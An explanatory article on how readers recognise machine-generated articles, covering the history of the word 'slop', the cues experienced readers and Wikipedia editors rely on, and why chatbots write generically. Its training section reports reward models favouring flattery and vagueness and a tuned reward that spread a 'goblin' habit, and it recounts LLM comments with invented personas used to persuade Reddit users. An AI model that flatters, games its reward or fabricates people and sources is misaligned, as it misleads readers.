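# How readers recognise machine-generated articles, and why low-effort AI text wastes their time

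## What is a machine-generated article, and what makes one low-effort?

A machine-generated article is a news story, opinion piece, blog post or similar text written wholly or mostly by a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program trained on vast amounts of text that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, anyone who can type a request has been able to get a finished article within a minute or so, and many people publish the results, usually without telling their readers. Readers have learned to look out for such text and call the worst of it "slop". Their complaints often confuse whether a machine wrote a text with whether it is worth reading, although a machine-generated article can be worth reading.

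### From a request to an article

Suppose someone types "Write 600 words on the closing of public swimming pools" into a chatbot. The program splits the request into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one of the more likely ones, partly at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. After perhaps 800 rounds, the article is finished. Because the choice is partly random, the same request usually produces a different article the next time.

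The probabilities come from training. Engineers first adjust the program until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of books, websites and other writing. They then adjust it further so that its answers follow instructions and get high ratings from the people who grade them, which is one reason the wording tends to be generic. Many chatbots can also search the web and add the pages they find to the text that the program continues. Even so, a likely next word may be false. If neither the request nor a search supplies any facts about a particular pool, the program can still produce a smooth sentence with a date and a sum of money in it. A fluent statement by an LLM that is false, or that its source does not support, is usually called a hallucination.

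Writers rely on chatbots to different degrees. In the lightest use, a writer finishes her own article and asks a chatbot to fix one clumsy sentence. Further along, a reporter writes an article in Portuguese, deciding the facts and the order of the argument herself, and has a chatbot translate it into English. Another reporter gives a chatbot notes and quotations and asks for a draft, which he may then correct line by line or not read at all. In the heaviest use, someone publishes whatever a one-line request returns. Some of these practices produce mixed articles, in which some passages read as human-written and others as machine-written. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, a review of the literature on the word "slop", treats this range as a spectrum and notes that people usually apply the word only towards one end.

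An invented example shows how far apart the ends are. A town council votes to close a swimming pool. A reporter sits through the meeting, telephones the caretaker the next morning, writes her story and asks a chatbot to smooth one sentence:

> The council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the Garrow Street pool in March. Ann Petrie, who had promised to save it, changed her vote after seeing a £340,000 estimate for a new boiler. The caretaker says the present boiler dates from 2019.

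Someone else, who has never been to the town, publishes the reply to the one-line request:

> Public swimming pools have long been at the heart of community life. As councils face mounting financial pressures, difficult choices lie ahead. By working together, residents and local leaders can find solutions that balance fiscal responsibility with public wellbeing.

A resident learns from the first version who changed her vote, and that her reason may not hold up. The second could describe any town in any year and contains nothing a resident could dispute. The versions differ mostly because the first draws on a meeting and a telephone call. If the reporter had given the chatbot her notes and asked for a draft, the result could have included the same vote, councillor and boiler.

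### Wording, checking and new information

Complaints about machine-generated articles tend to conflate three properties, all present in the pool example: who worded the text, whether it was vetted, and whether it contains anything new. A text is vetted when someone or something able to judge its claims tests them before publication. Each property can vary independently of the others, and most of the combinations occur in real cases.

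In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed an AI-generated summer reading list that credited real authors with books that do not exist. The software developer Simon Willison, who collects such cases on his weblog, recounts in *41 posts tagged "slop"* how an executive of the newspaper's owner explained that nobody there had reviewed the section. It came from the syndication company King Features, and the newspaper had assumed that there was an editorial process before the section reached it. This is the plainest kind of failure, because a machine wrote the text, the publisher did not check it, and the only new information in it was false.

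From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted LLM-written comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, to see whether the comments could change people's minds. The researchers read the comments before posting them, but they were checking for harmful or unethical content, and they let through comments in which the supposed writer described a family that did not exist. A text can pass one kind of review and still be false, so it matters what a reviewer checks for.

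Unchecked machine text can also contain new information. In May 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher complained about the bug reports users were filing for a software project called Pi. The users had seen something go wrong, which was worth knowing, but they had a chatbot write it up, and the chatbot added confident guesses about the cause. Ronacher wanted only what the person had done, expected and seen, with the exact error message.

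People can also produce low-effort writing without a machine. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* describes how poor writers around London's Grub Street in the early 1700s turned out pamphlets, sensational stories and hack journalism, whatever would sell, and Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary recorded "grubstreet" as a name for any "mean" (inferior) production. Newspapers also print filler because they have pages to fill whether or not enough has happened, as the linguist Adam Aleksic points out in *notes on slop*. By contrast, the reporter with the translated story uses a machine's wording, but the facts are her own, and her article is not low-effort if she carefully checks the English against her notes before it appears.

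Low-effort text is text that someone publishes with little human thought, checking or added knowledge, whether a person or a machine worded it. LLMs have made it possible to produce far more of it. Before them, writing 600 grammatical words took somebody at least an hour, so an article's existence was weak evidence that a person had given its subject some attention. Grub Street's writers also faced the costs of paper, typesetting and distribution, which MINT Research argues held the volume down. Producing one more article with an LLM costs almost nothing.

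### How "slop" came to mean AI text

Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) gives the first sense of "slop", in the 1700s, as soft mud. In the 1800s it came to mean food waste fed to pigs, and then rubbish in general. People applied it to bad writing long before computers existed. In the comments on *Ask LLOG*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one commenter quotes an 1897 book reviewer who complained that Americans read London-approved books whenever they were "not reading slop". The commenter also quotes a comic verse from 1920 about a man who reads every kind of "printed junk".

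Writers disagree about how "slop" became internet slang. In *What is "slop," exactly?*, the journalist Max Read traces it to the message board 4chan, where an antisemitic compound from 2016 became a common name for cheap processed food. A commenter on Language Log thinks no such origin is needed, because comparing bad writing to pig feed is so obvious that writers may have done it independently many times. On either account, "slop" was already a general insult for low-effort online content, whoever made it, before AI arrived. Read dates its close association with AI to early 2024 at the earliest.

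Scattered uses of "slop" for AI material go back further. A *New York Times* article, published in Malaysia by The Star as *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024), links them to the release of image generators in 2022 and says they appeared on 4chan, on the programmers' forum Hacker News and in YouTube comments. In a mailing-list post headed *Word*, the word researcher Garson O'Toole (2024) cited a *Rolling Stone* piece of 27 January 2024 whose writer called "synthetic information" the fancy term for AI-generated slop. On 6 May that year, someone posting on X as "deepfates" predicted that "slop" would become the word for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

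Two days later Willison took up the comparison on his weblog, and his post did much to popularise the word. He used LLMs constantly and said so, but in Willison (2024), *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, he called it rude to share machine-generated content without reviewing it first. He added that not all AI content is slop, just as not all advertising is spam. It helped the word spread that Google began placing AI-written answers above its American search results that same month, and that one of them suggested using glue to make cheese stick to a pizza. Willison told the *New York Times* that he had probably been "quite late to the party", and the newspaper was unsure whether the word would last.

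The term "AI slop" was still in use in November 2025, when Australia's Macquarie Dictionary made it word of the year. Its committee and the public both voted for it, according to The New Daily's *Macquarie's word of the year is a load of slop* (2025). Merriam-Webster chose "slop" in December, and the American Dialect Society did the same in January 2026. The society had nominated "AI slop" a year earlier, but Ben Zimmer (2026) reported in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* that people now often understood "slop" to mean AI slop without the "AI". On 1 December 2026 Oxford chose a related word, "slopaganda", which Heaton (2026) explains in *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* as low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and spread widely online.

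### What the definitions disagree about

Willison defines slop as AI-generated content that is both unrequested and unreviewed. Merriam-Webster defines it as low-quality digital content made by AI, usually in quantity, whether or not anyone requested or reviewed it. Macquarie Dictionary (2025) combines elements of both, defining slop as low-quality AI content, often containing errors, that the user did not request.

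"Unrequested" is not a useful condition for articles, because hardly any reader asks for an article before an editor publishes it, so nearly every newspaper article qualifies. "Unreviewed" is more useful. It covers the *Sun-Times* reading list without any argument about taste, and a publisher can confirm or deny it, as this one did. But readers cannot see on the page whether an article was reviewed. They can see low quality, or think they can, but MINT Research objects that dictionaries never state the standard by which they judge it, and an elegant article with an invented source will seem good until somebody checks the source. Willison does not apply his two conditions strictly, since he called the Zurich comments "grade A slop" while granting that humans had reviewed them.

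Slop can also be defined by effort. A Bluesky user whom Willison quoted in March 2026 defined it as something that "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". *Why Slop Matters* (2026), an academic paper by Cody Kommers and colleagues, gives three typical features of AI slop. One is related to effort, in that the content takes less labour to make than it would have without AI. The others are that it looks competent but has little beneath the surface, and that it is easy to make more of it. Kommers and colleagues present these as family resemblances and think slop can't be strictly defined. MINT Research raises two problems with using effort as a criterion: outsiders can seldom observe it, and saving labour does not in itself make a result worse.

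Some writers define slop without requiring that a machine made it. Aleksic defines it as form without content, which includes junk mail and Hallmark films. Read leans towards applying the word to anything so fully optimised for easy production and consumption that it has lost all character, though he concedes that this might include an ordinary hammer. *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (Making Science Public, 2026), a collection of words derived from "slop", records that people also use the word itself for any AI-generated content, whatever its quality. This is the least helpful use because it judges a text's worth by a guess about who worded it. Scientific American warns against it for much the same reason, since it dismisses the minority of AI-assisted work worth keeping.

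### Right and wrong guesses

Whether a machine worded a text is a matter of fact, and a reader or a detector (software that estimates whether a text is machine-generated) can get it wrong in two ways. The true positive rate is the share of machine-generated texts that they correctly identify. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that they wrongly call machine-generated. Neither rate is very informative without the other, because a reader who calls every article machine-generated has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%.

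A third number, the base rate, is the share of machine-generated texts among all those a reader meets. It decides how far to trust an accusation. Take an imaginary reader with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and give her 1,000 articles. If the base rate is 50%, she flags 450 of the 500 machine-generated articles and 25 of the 500 human ones, so about 95% of her accusations are right. If it is 2%, she flags 18 of the 20 machine-generated articles and 49 of the 980 human ones. Now nearly three accusations in four fall on a human writer, although her skill has not changed at all. With T for the true positive rate, F for the false positive rate and B for the base rate, the share of her accusations that are correct is

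T × B / (T × B + F × (1 − B)).

Anyone who measures how often readers or detectors guess correctly has to class each article as either human-written or machine-generated. Some articles mix human and machine wording, so the tester must first decide how much machine wording makes an article machine-generated. A different threshold will give different rates for the same guesses.

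## Which features of an article tell readers that a chatbot wrote it?

A cue is a feature of a text that a reader takes as a sign of who or what wrote it. Some cues are single words, and others appear only when a reader considers what an article has told her. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected cues from five experienced readers who worked with text for a living and often used LLMs. All five read the same 300 articles, half of them machine-generated, and wrote a paragraph explaining each judgement. The machine-generated articles came from three 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

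The researchers then used GPT-4o to sort the 1,500 explanations by the kinds of cue they mentioned. Vocabulary came up in 53.1% of them, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7%, quotations in 22.3% and clarity in 19.5%. The shares add up to more than 100% because most explanations mentioned several kinds. The explanations cover both right and wrong judgements, and include cues that pointed to a human author as well as to a machine, so a cue that these experienced readers mentioned often may still be unreliable.

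### Words and sentences

AI vocabulary means the words and phrases that LLMs use much more often than human writers do. The five readers' list included "delve", "tapestry", "testament", "crucial", "vibrant" and "underscores". A restaurant review might promise "a vibrant tapestry of flavours". These are ordinary English words, so one of them alone is weak evidence. When the experienced readers mistook a human's article for AI text, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

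Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a field guide for the encyclopedia's editors, also accepts that one or two such words may be a coincidence, but it counts a dense cluster of them, in text added since 2022, among the strongest signs of a chatbot. The words also go out of date, and by October 2026 the guide's list for the newest models had plainer entries, such as "quietly", "steady" and "practical".

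Verbs of speech are a less obvious part of the same cue. Newspaper reporters write "says" over and over, but the five readers noticed that LLMs prefer variations such as "notes" and "explains". Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, reviewed 44 studies, most of them about models older than GPT-4o. They report that LLMs do use "say" less than people do, and that nearly every study that compared vocabulary range found it narrower in LLM text.

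Rewording an article does not necessarily remove its telltale vocabulary. Russell and her co-authors had GPT-4o paraphrase some of its own articles sentence by sentence. Readers then cited vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations, compared with 69.8% for unparaphrased GPT-4o articles.

The best-known sentence pattern in chatbot writing is "not just this but that", as in "The market is not just a place to shop but the heart of the town". The first half denies a claim that no one made. Another pattern is the list of three, such as "fresh, affordable and sustainable". People use both patterns too, but the readers noticed the repetition. One remarked on "listings of specifically three ideas", which appear whether or not there are three things to list.

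Machine-written sentences also tend to be alike in length and structure, whereas the readers took short, choppy sentences or a mixture of lengths as signs of a human writer. In the studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc reviewed, LLM sentences were usually more complex than human ones. This may have reversed with the newest models, since Wikipedia's editors describe their sentences as shorter, mostly between 8 and 20 words. These shorter sentences are easier to read but just as uniform.

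Readers also took faultless grammar as a sign of a chatbot. The human-written articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, whose editors correct mistakes, but the readers still found them looser, with sentence fragments, brackets and dashes. Formality, a related cue, came up in 12.3% of explanations. The readers expected a person to use contractions, slang and filler words like "just" and "really". One of the five relied on formality so heavily that they misjudged most of the articles by o1-pro, which used contractions freely.

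The dash shows that a punctuation cue can become misleading from one year to the next. Readers of the 2024 articles took dashes as a sign of a human writer, and the older studies also found fewer of them in LLM text. By late 2025, many people regarded the em dash as the typical mark of a chatbot. Wikipedia's editors felt they had to reassure writers that no one was "taking your em-dashes away", in a version of their guide quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025).

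### Layout, quotations and names

Formatting came up in 15.0% of explanations. Readers pointed to headings with every main word capitalised, paragraphs of nearly equal length, and lists in which each item opens with a bold label and a colon:

> **Improved Safety:** The new crossing will help pedestrians reach the station safely.

In October 2026, Markdown was among the most common signs of chatbot writing on Wikipedia. Chatbots use this simple code to mark bold type and headings, but Wikipedia uses a different code, so pasted Markdown can leave stray asterisks on the page. Sometimes a whole instruction is left in the text, as in January 2024, when someone added a passage to the article on hydrocarbon economies describing what "this section would speculate on". A leftover instruction is much better evidence than any choice of word, because people hardly ever write one by accident.

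Readers recognised many of the articles by their quotations. One reader complained that in a GPT-4o article "every expert speaks the same way", and that they all sounded like the surrounding text. In the paraphrased articles, the quotations often came at the end of each paragraph. A chatbot might have a resident say, "This initiative represents a meaningful step forward for our community," whereas a real resident answering the telephone might say, "About time." Human reporters also tend to quote in snippets, because they have to fit what somebody actually said into their own sentences.

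In this experiment, the researchers gave each model a headline, a subtitle, a length and the name of a publication, and asked for quotations from relevant experts. No one had interviewed any experts for the articles, so the models had no fresh remarks to quote, which explains the sameness of style that readers noticed.

The experts' names were also repetitive. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet articles, and Dr. Emily Carter and Dr. Sarah Thompson turned up regardless of the subject. Only one of the five readers noticed these names. The percentages come from a few dozen articles by two 2024 models, and many real scientists are called Sarah, so the name alone proves little. The name is more suspicious if the article gives the expert a title but no employer, and a search finds nobody by that name in the field.

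The o1-pro model usually named real people instead of using stock names. Its article about the search for a ninth planet attributed whole paragraphs of speech to working astronomers, and it was the only machine-generated article that most of the five readers took for human work. Using real names removes the stock-name cue and creates a worse problem, because a reader who looks the astronomers up will find that they exist.

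### What the article leaves out

Some cues concern an article's content more than its wording. One is over-explanation, as in "The factory will close, which means that its workers will lose their jobs." The readers mentioned this kind of padding in their comments on clarity, along with irrelevant detail and poor flow. Their comments on originality described writing that was safe, predictable and short of jokes. They enjoyed a human writer's phrase "catnip for a certain type of Reddit user", whereas a similar attempt in o1-pro's output had penguins that "stand on their own flippers".

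The machine-generated articles also tended to be cheerful. Readers mentioned tone in 9.3% of their explanations and the avoidance of dark subjects in 3.1%. One reader objected that a GPT-4o article about a disease moved too quickly from its horrors to hopeful quotations and possible cures. Openings, mentioned in 7.3% of explanations, were often generic or set a scene, such as a drab November morning, without giving readers the background they needed.

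Wikipedia's advice page describes how LLMs replace facts with praise. In its example, an LLM turns "inventor of the first train-coupling device" into "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is much less informative. The editors have found many real cases. In June 2023, an article about the Algerian town of Douéra gave the population as about 56,998 and added that this was "creating a lively community within its borders", a remark that could apply to any town. LLMs often end sentences with such remarks, using phrases that begin with an "-ing" verb, such as "highlighting", "reflecting" or "marking a pivotal moment".

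Vague descriptions of people and their roles also suggest that a chatbot wrote an article. The editors contrast stating that John Doe was a company's chief executive with saying that sources identified him as "being associated with leadership" of it. They listed such vague connections among the most common signs in October 2026. Another form of vagueness is citing unnamed authorities. A June 2025 addition to the article on the Haolai River in China said the river was "of interest to researchers and conservationists" but named none. Terčon and Dobrovoljc also found that LLMs use the word "researchers" more often than people do.

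Even a citation to a named source can be false. In August 2025 an article about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide cited ABC News coverage of incidents nearby as "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue", but the news report in the reference did not exist. A reader could have suspected the sentence because of the word "underscoring", but she would have had to look for the report to discover the problem.

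Endings came up in 13.1% of explanations. The typical machine-generated ending repeats the article's main points and expresses hope, whereas human journalists more often stop when they run out of material. Wikipedia's editors have identified a formula for machine-generated endings, which say that the subject faces challenges despite its success and that future efforts may overcome them. In March 2025, somebody added an ending like this to the Panama Canal article, suggesting that investment in technology could help the canal stay relevant.

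Readers mentioned factual errors in only 7.2% of their explanations. One caught an article wrongly claiming that "quad axel", a skating jump, is another name for the backflip. But the readers were not hired to check facts, and Russell and her co-authors did not measure the articles' accuracy. Most of what the readers noticed was visible in the text without any checking.

### One paragraph, phrase by phrase

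The following news item is invented and contains as many of the cues as will fit:

> In a significant development for local residents, the Tarn Lane footbridge has reopened, marking a pivotal moment in the town's journey. The bridge is not just a crossing but a symbol of connection, resilience and hope. "This project underscores our commitment to fostering safe, accessible and sustainable travel," said Dr. Emily Carter, a transport expert. Experts believe the reopening could bring a range of benefits. While challenges remain, the bridge stands as a testament to what communities can achieve together.

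A reporter who had visited the bridge and made some telephone calls might have written this instead:

> The Tarn Lane footbridge reopened on Monday, seven months after a lorry hit it. The repair cost £212,000, and the council is still trying to recover the money from the haulier's insurer. Wheelchair users can't cross yet because the lift on the station side needs a new motor. "I've been going round by the ring road since March," said Joan Pell, 71. "Forty minutes, for a newspaper."

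| Phrase in the first version | Cue | Style or substance |
|---|---|---|
| "significant", "pivotal", "underscores", "fostering", "testament" | AI vocabulary | Style |
| "marking a pivotal moment in the town's journey" | Importance asserted in an "-ing" phrase | Substance: no sign of what has changed |
| "not just a crossing but a symbol" | "Not just this but that" | Style |
| "connection, resilience and hope"; "safe, accessible and sustainable" | Lists of three | Style |
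| "This project underscores our commitment…" | Quotation that sounds like the article | Both: stiff wording, and perhaps no speaker |
| "Dr. Emily Carter, a transport expert" | Stock name and title | Both: a familiar name, and no employer to contact |
| "Experts believe"; "a range of benefits" | Unnamed authority, unspecified claim | Substance: nobody to ask and nothing to check |
| "While challenges remain…" | Optimistic conclusion | Substance: no challenge or achievement named |

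Grammar, punctuation and formatting also count as style, and over-explanation mostly counts as missing substance because it takes up space that could hold another fact.

If an editor removed every style cue from the first version, it might read, "The Tarn Lane footbridge has reopened. A transport expert welcomed the news. Some problems remain." Few readers would suspect a chatbot, but a resident would still learn only that the bridge was open. A chatbot given the reporter's notes might write, "The reopening marks a pivotal moment for Tarn Lane, where a lorry strike in March led to a £212,000 repair." That sentence contains a stock phrase, but it also gives the cause and cost of the repair.

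Style cues therefore help readers judge who worded an article, but a lack of substance is a reason not to read it. A chatbot may still have made up the specific details, and Joan Pell, her forty minutes and Dr. Carter are all invented. But a doubtful reader can check a specific claim, for example by going to the station and looking at the lift.

### What inexperienced readers look at instead

Russell and her co-authors also tested four people who did not use LLMs for writing, and these readers did hardly better than chance. They looked at many of the same features, including vocabulary, grammar and tone, but had the wrong idea of how a chatbot writes.

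Much AI vocabulary consists of everyday words such as "crucial", "key" and "additionally". What matters is how often they occur and which words appear around them. Some readers treated any fancy or rare word as a sign of AI, but unusual words can also suggest a human writer. One experienced reader decided that a person had written a food article partly because it described things as "chunky" and "musky".

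The inexperienced readers also thought that people were more likely than machines to write grammatical sentences, when the reverse is true. They took neutral writing as a sign of a machine, which led them to accuse many human writers of using AI. But news agencies such as the Associated Press, which supplied some of the human-written articles, expect their reporters to write neutrally, so readers who rely on this sign are detecting a convention of news reporting.

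### The reasons people give in practice

In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (November 2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues studied the reasons people give when they identify AI writing for their own purposes, outside experiments. They collected 11,882 tags that editors placed on English Wikipedia pages between October 2024 and September 2026 to mark suspected AI text. Editors gave a reason for 6,046 of them. For comparison, the researchers used 74 questionnaires from high-school students and undergraduates in Vermont, some of whom answered both before and after a workshop. They did not test whether any of the identifications were correct.

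Over 90% of the students said they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something, but they described conflicting signs. Some mentioned "flowery language" and long sentences, others "bland" prose and short sentences. Some took mistakes as evidence of a clumsy machine, while others took the absence of mistakes as evidence of a precise one. Some found AI writing "overly friendly" and others found it "very formal". One student said its grammar was extremely formal and also contained many errors.

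The students largely agreed that AI writing was neutral, unemotional and noncommittal. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, tagged passages for a "promotional tone", "puffery" and being "too enthusiastic".

Morgenstern and colleagues explain this by what each group expects. Friends who are texting expect each other to have feelings and opinions, so a balanced answer seems wrong. An encyclopedia is supposed to be neutral, so enthusiasm seems wrong. On this account, people often notice a mismatch between a text and its setting and take it as a sign of AI. The students' repeated use of "too" and "overly" supports this idea. One complained that AI messages had all the "grammar stuff you do not need for texting someone".

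Mismatch probably explains much of the conflict, but the two groups may also have noticed the same habit. "A vibrant town with a rich cultural heritage" is enthusiastic but takes no position, so it's fair for an editor to call it promotional and for a student to complain that it has no opinion. Russell's experienced readers described the tone of machine-generated articles as neutral or positive, which fits both complaints.

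People can also call a text AI-written to win an argument. The students read a short exchange about whether it is ever acceptable to "ghost" someone, meaning to cut off contact without explanation. One person says it never is. The other replies that it depends on the circumstances, such as whether somebody is in danger, and the first person answers "this feels very chatgpt". When asked why, some students pointed to the reply's dashes and balanced tone. Others thought the first person simply didn't like the reply and wanted to dismiss it. Such an accusation may therefore reflect the accuser's opinion more than the text itself.

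### How Wikipedia's guide compares

The editors' stated reasons overlap with the cues in Russell's experiment. They cited typical LLM vocabulary in 24.3% of their reasons, superficial analysis in 16.0%, a promotional tone in 13.2% and exaggerated significance in 8.6%. But in 21.7% they cited a pattern of AI use by the person who had added the text, evidence that the five experienced readers did not have. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so these shares also reflect the habits of a small group.

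The most common reason, at 40.4%, was a reference to the guide itself. Editors add patterns to the guide that they have seen while tagging, and later editors then cite the guide in their own tags. Of the 797 people who placed tags, 66 had also edited the guide.

The researchers measured how far citing the guide goes with a narrower vocabulary of reasons. They used Heaps' law, a rule of thumb for how the number of different words, V, grows with the total number of words, N:

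V = K × N^β

The researchers fit the constants K and β to the text. If β is close to 1, nearly every additional word is one that hasn't appeared before, and if it is close to 0, the writers have almost stopped using new words. β was 0.44 for reasons that cited the guide and 0.60 for the others, so ten times as much text would contain about 2.8 times as many different words in the first group and about 4 times as many in the second. The guide may have narrowed what editors look for, but editors who can link to a list also have less need to describe anything.

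Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that included any textual feature fell from roughly 80% to under 20%. More and more editors just linked to a noticeboard where others had already discussed the page. That may be efficient for people who know the discussion, but an outsider can't tell from the tag what the problem was.

The guide's editors are more cautious than this use of it suggests. They describe the signs as observations, warn that some may not apply outside Wikipedia, and point out that people also produce these patterns, since LLMs learned from human writing. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* highlights their advice to look for several signs together. They also ask other editors not to treat the signs as the problem. Deleting the bold type and the word "underscoring" from the article about the pancake restaurant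 would have made it look better without fixing its citation of a news report that didn't exist.

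## Why do chatbots write in generic phrases, and do the signs last?

An LLM writes by choosing likely continuations, and when it has no details of a particular case, the most likely words are those that suit many cases. Suppose a chatbot has written "The Tarn Lane footbridge has reopened after". In the news stories that models learn from, bridges reopen after repairs, after months of work and occasionally after a collision with a lorry. If the request does not mention a lorry, "months of" might have a probability of 20% and "a lorry" 0.1%. The chatbot will usually write about months of work, and will do the same in articles about other bridges.

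How generic a chatbot's writing is depends on how the program picks its words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a study of phrases that LLMs repeat, cites earlier research showing that a program that always looks for the most probable text produces bland, repetitive prose. Choosing partly at random mostly stops the repetition within an article, but the same phrases can still recur across separate articles that each make sense on their own.

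Likelihood can't be the whole explanation. A model that had learned perfectly how often people use each word, and chose words at those same rates, would use "delve" about as often as people do. Favouring likely words makes common wording more common, but "delve" was rare in 2022. Something must have raised its probability, and the leading candidate is the tuning that follows the first stage of training.

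### What the ratings reward

Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of how it tunes its models. The company takes a model that can already predict text and trains it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. During reinforcement learning, the model then produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well.

People can't score millions of answers, so developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to do it. They show it pairs of answers and tell it which one a person chose. If it gives two answers the scores a and b, the probability that a person would choose the first is

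1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The reward model has to infer what made the chosen answers better. If people choose tidy-looking answers slightly more often, it may learn to give those answers higher scores.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how reward models respond to five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions, exaggerating the feature while changing as little else as possible. One vague rewrite reads, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The original stated that exercise reduces a particular kind of fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes.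 The researchers then compared the choices of four reward models and three chatbot judges with the majority view of three people.

The reward models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with people least about lists, because people liked them too. They disagreed most about jargon and vagueness, where more than half of their choices went against the human majority. On flattery, the chatbots were further from people's preferences than the reward models were, choosing the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Across all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

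The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from the reward models' training data, people chose the list-formatted answer in 65.5% of the cases where only one answer had a list. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference that the reward models turned into a strong one. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters don't penalise vague statements because they are hard to prove false. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since a rater might catch a wrong date for the reopening of a footbridge but could hardly mark "a pivotal moment" as an error.

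These were openly available reward models, and the ones behind commercial chatbots may behave differently. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a rare account of how tuning changed a commercial chatbot's vocabulary. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced only 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

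OpenAI found that its reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher when an answer mentioned a goblin or gremlin. The habit of mentioning them then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, because training does not confine a habit to the setting where it was rewarded. Some of the answers that mentioned goblins also went back into the training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too. A similar accident could have produced the overuse of "delve", although OpenAI's account does not cover that word.

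### Six hundred words from one fact

The request itself is another cause of generic phrases. "Write 600 words on the reopening of the Tarn Lane footbridge" contains only one fact, that the footbridge has reopened. A model can draw on thousands of pages from its training to write about a famous subject such as the Panama Canal, but it has no details about something that happened last Monday in a small town unless it searches or the writer supplies notes. It could stop after one sentence, but the request is for 600 words, and tuning may also have favoured longer answers.

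The remaining words have to be either general or invented. A general statement, such as "bridges connect communities", is safe because it is true of every bridge. A model is more likely to invent things when the request calls for specific details, such as the expert quotations in Russell's experiment. Terčon and Dobrovoljc reviewed a study in which a model wrote case descriptions of patients in Japanese, and some of the diseases and drugs in them do not exist.

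### Measuring over-use

Researchers measure over-use by dividing a word's frequency in model output by its frequency in human text:

over-use ratio = frequency in model output / frequency in human text.

If a model uses "vibrant" 400 times per million words and people use it 20 times per million, the ratio is 20. A ratio of 1 would mean that the word doesn't help tell a model's text from a person's.

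Paech and colleagues calculated such ratios for short stories, using 2,000 outputs from each model. For single words, their human figures came from a general database of word frequencies. For phrases, they used stories from Reddit and old books from Project Gutenberg, and ignored small words such as "against" and "her". These are some of the results for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google:

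| Word or phrase | Over-use ratio |
|---|---|
| "Elara" (a character's name) | 85,513 |
| "unsettlingly" | 3,833 |
| "shimmered" | 2,882 |
| "heart hammered ribs" | 1,192 |
| "voice trembling slightly" | 731 |
| "felt profound sense" | 550 |

Models from the same family repeated similar phrases, but these phrases differed between families. The sentence pattern "It's not X, it's Y" had a much lower ratio, at most 6.3, but readers may notice it more because it can appear in an article on any subject.

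A very large ratio often just means that people hardly ever use the word. If people wrote "Elara" once in 100 million words, a model would reach a ratio of 85,513 by using it once in about 1,170 words. The ratios also depend on the kind of writing, so a phrase about a hammering heart is unlikely to appear in a report on a council meeting.

A word that is already common can spread to many more articles even when its use grows by a small ratio. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million research articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 suspected AI words. The share of articles containing "enhance" rose from 28.1% in 2021 to 65.3% in 2025, which is only 2.3 times as high but an increase of 37 percentage points. The share containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% to 22.8%, which is nearly 29 times as high but an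 increase of only 22 points.

Thelwall and Kousha also estimated how much the presence of a word reveals. If s is the share of articles containing it in 2025 and b the share in 2021, and chatbots caused the whole increase, then the fraction of the 2025 articles that have the word because of a chatbot is

(s − b) / s.

About 97% of the articles that contain "underscores" would not have contained it without chatbots. For "crucial", which rose from 29.8% to 60.6% of articles, the figure is only 51%, which helps explain why experienced readers made mistakes when they relied on that word. Even "underscores" is evidence only that a chatbot probably touched the wording, perhaps to translate or polish a researcher's own draft.

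### Words that faded and words that stayed

Because Thelwall and Kousha counted year by year, their figures also show how long the signs lasted. The table gives the share of articles that contain each word:

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| "showcasing" | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| "intricate" | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
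| "underscore" | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
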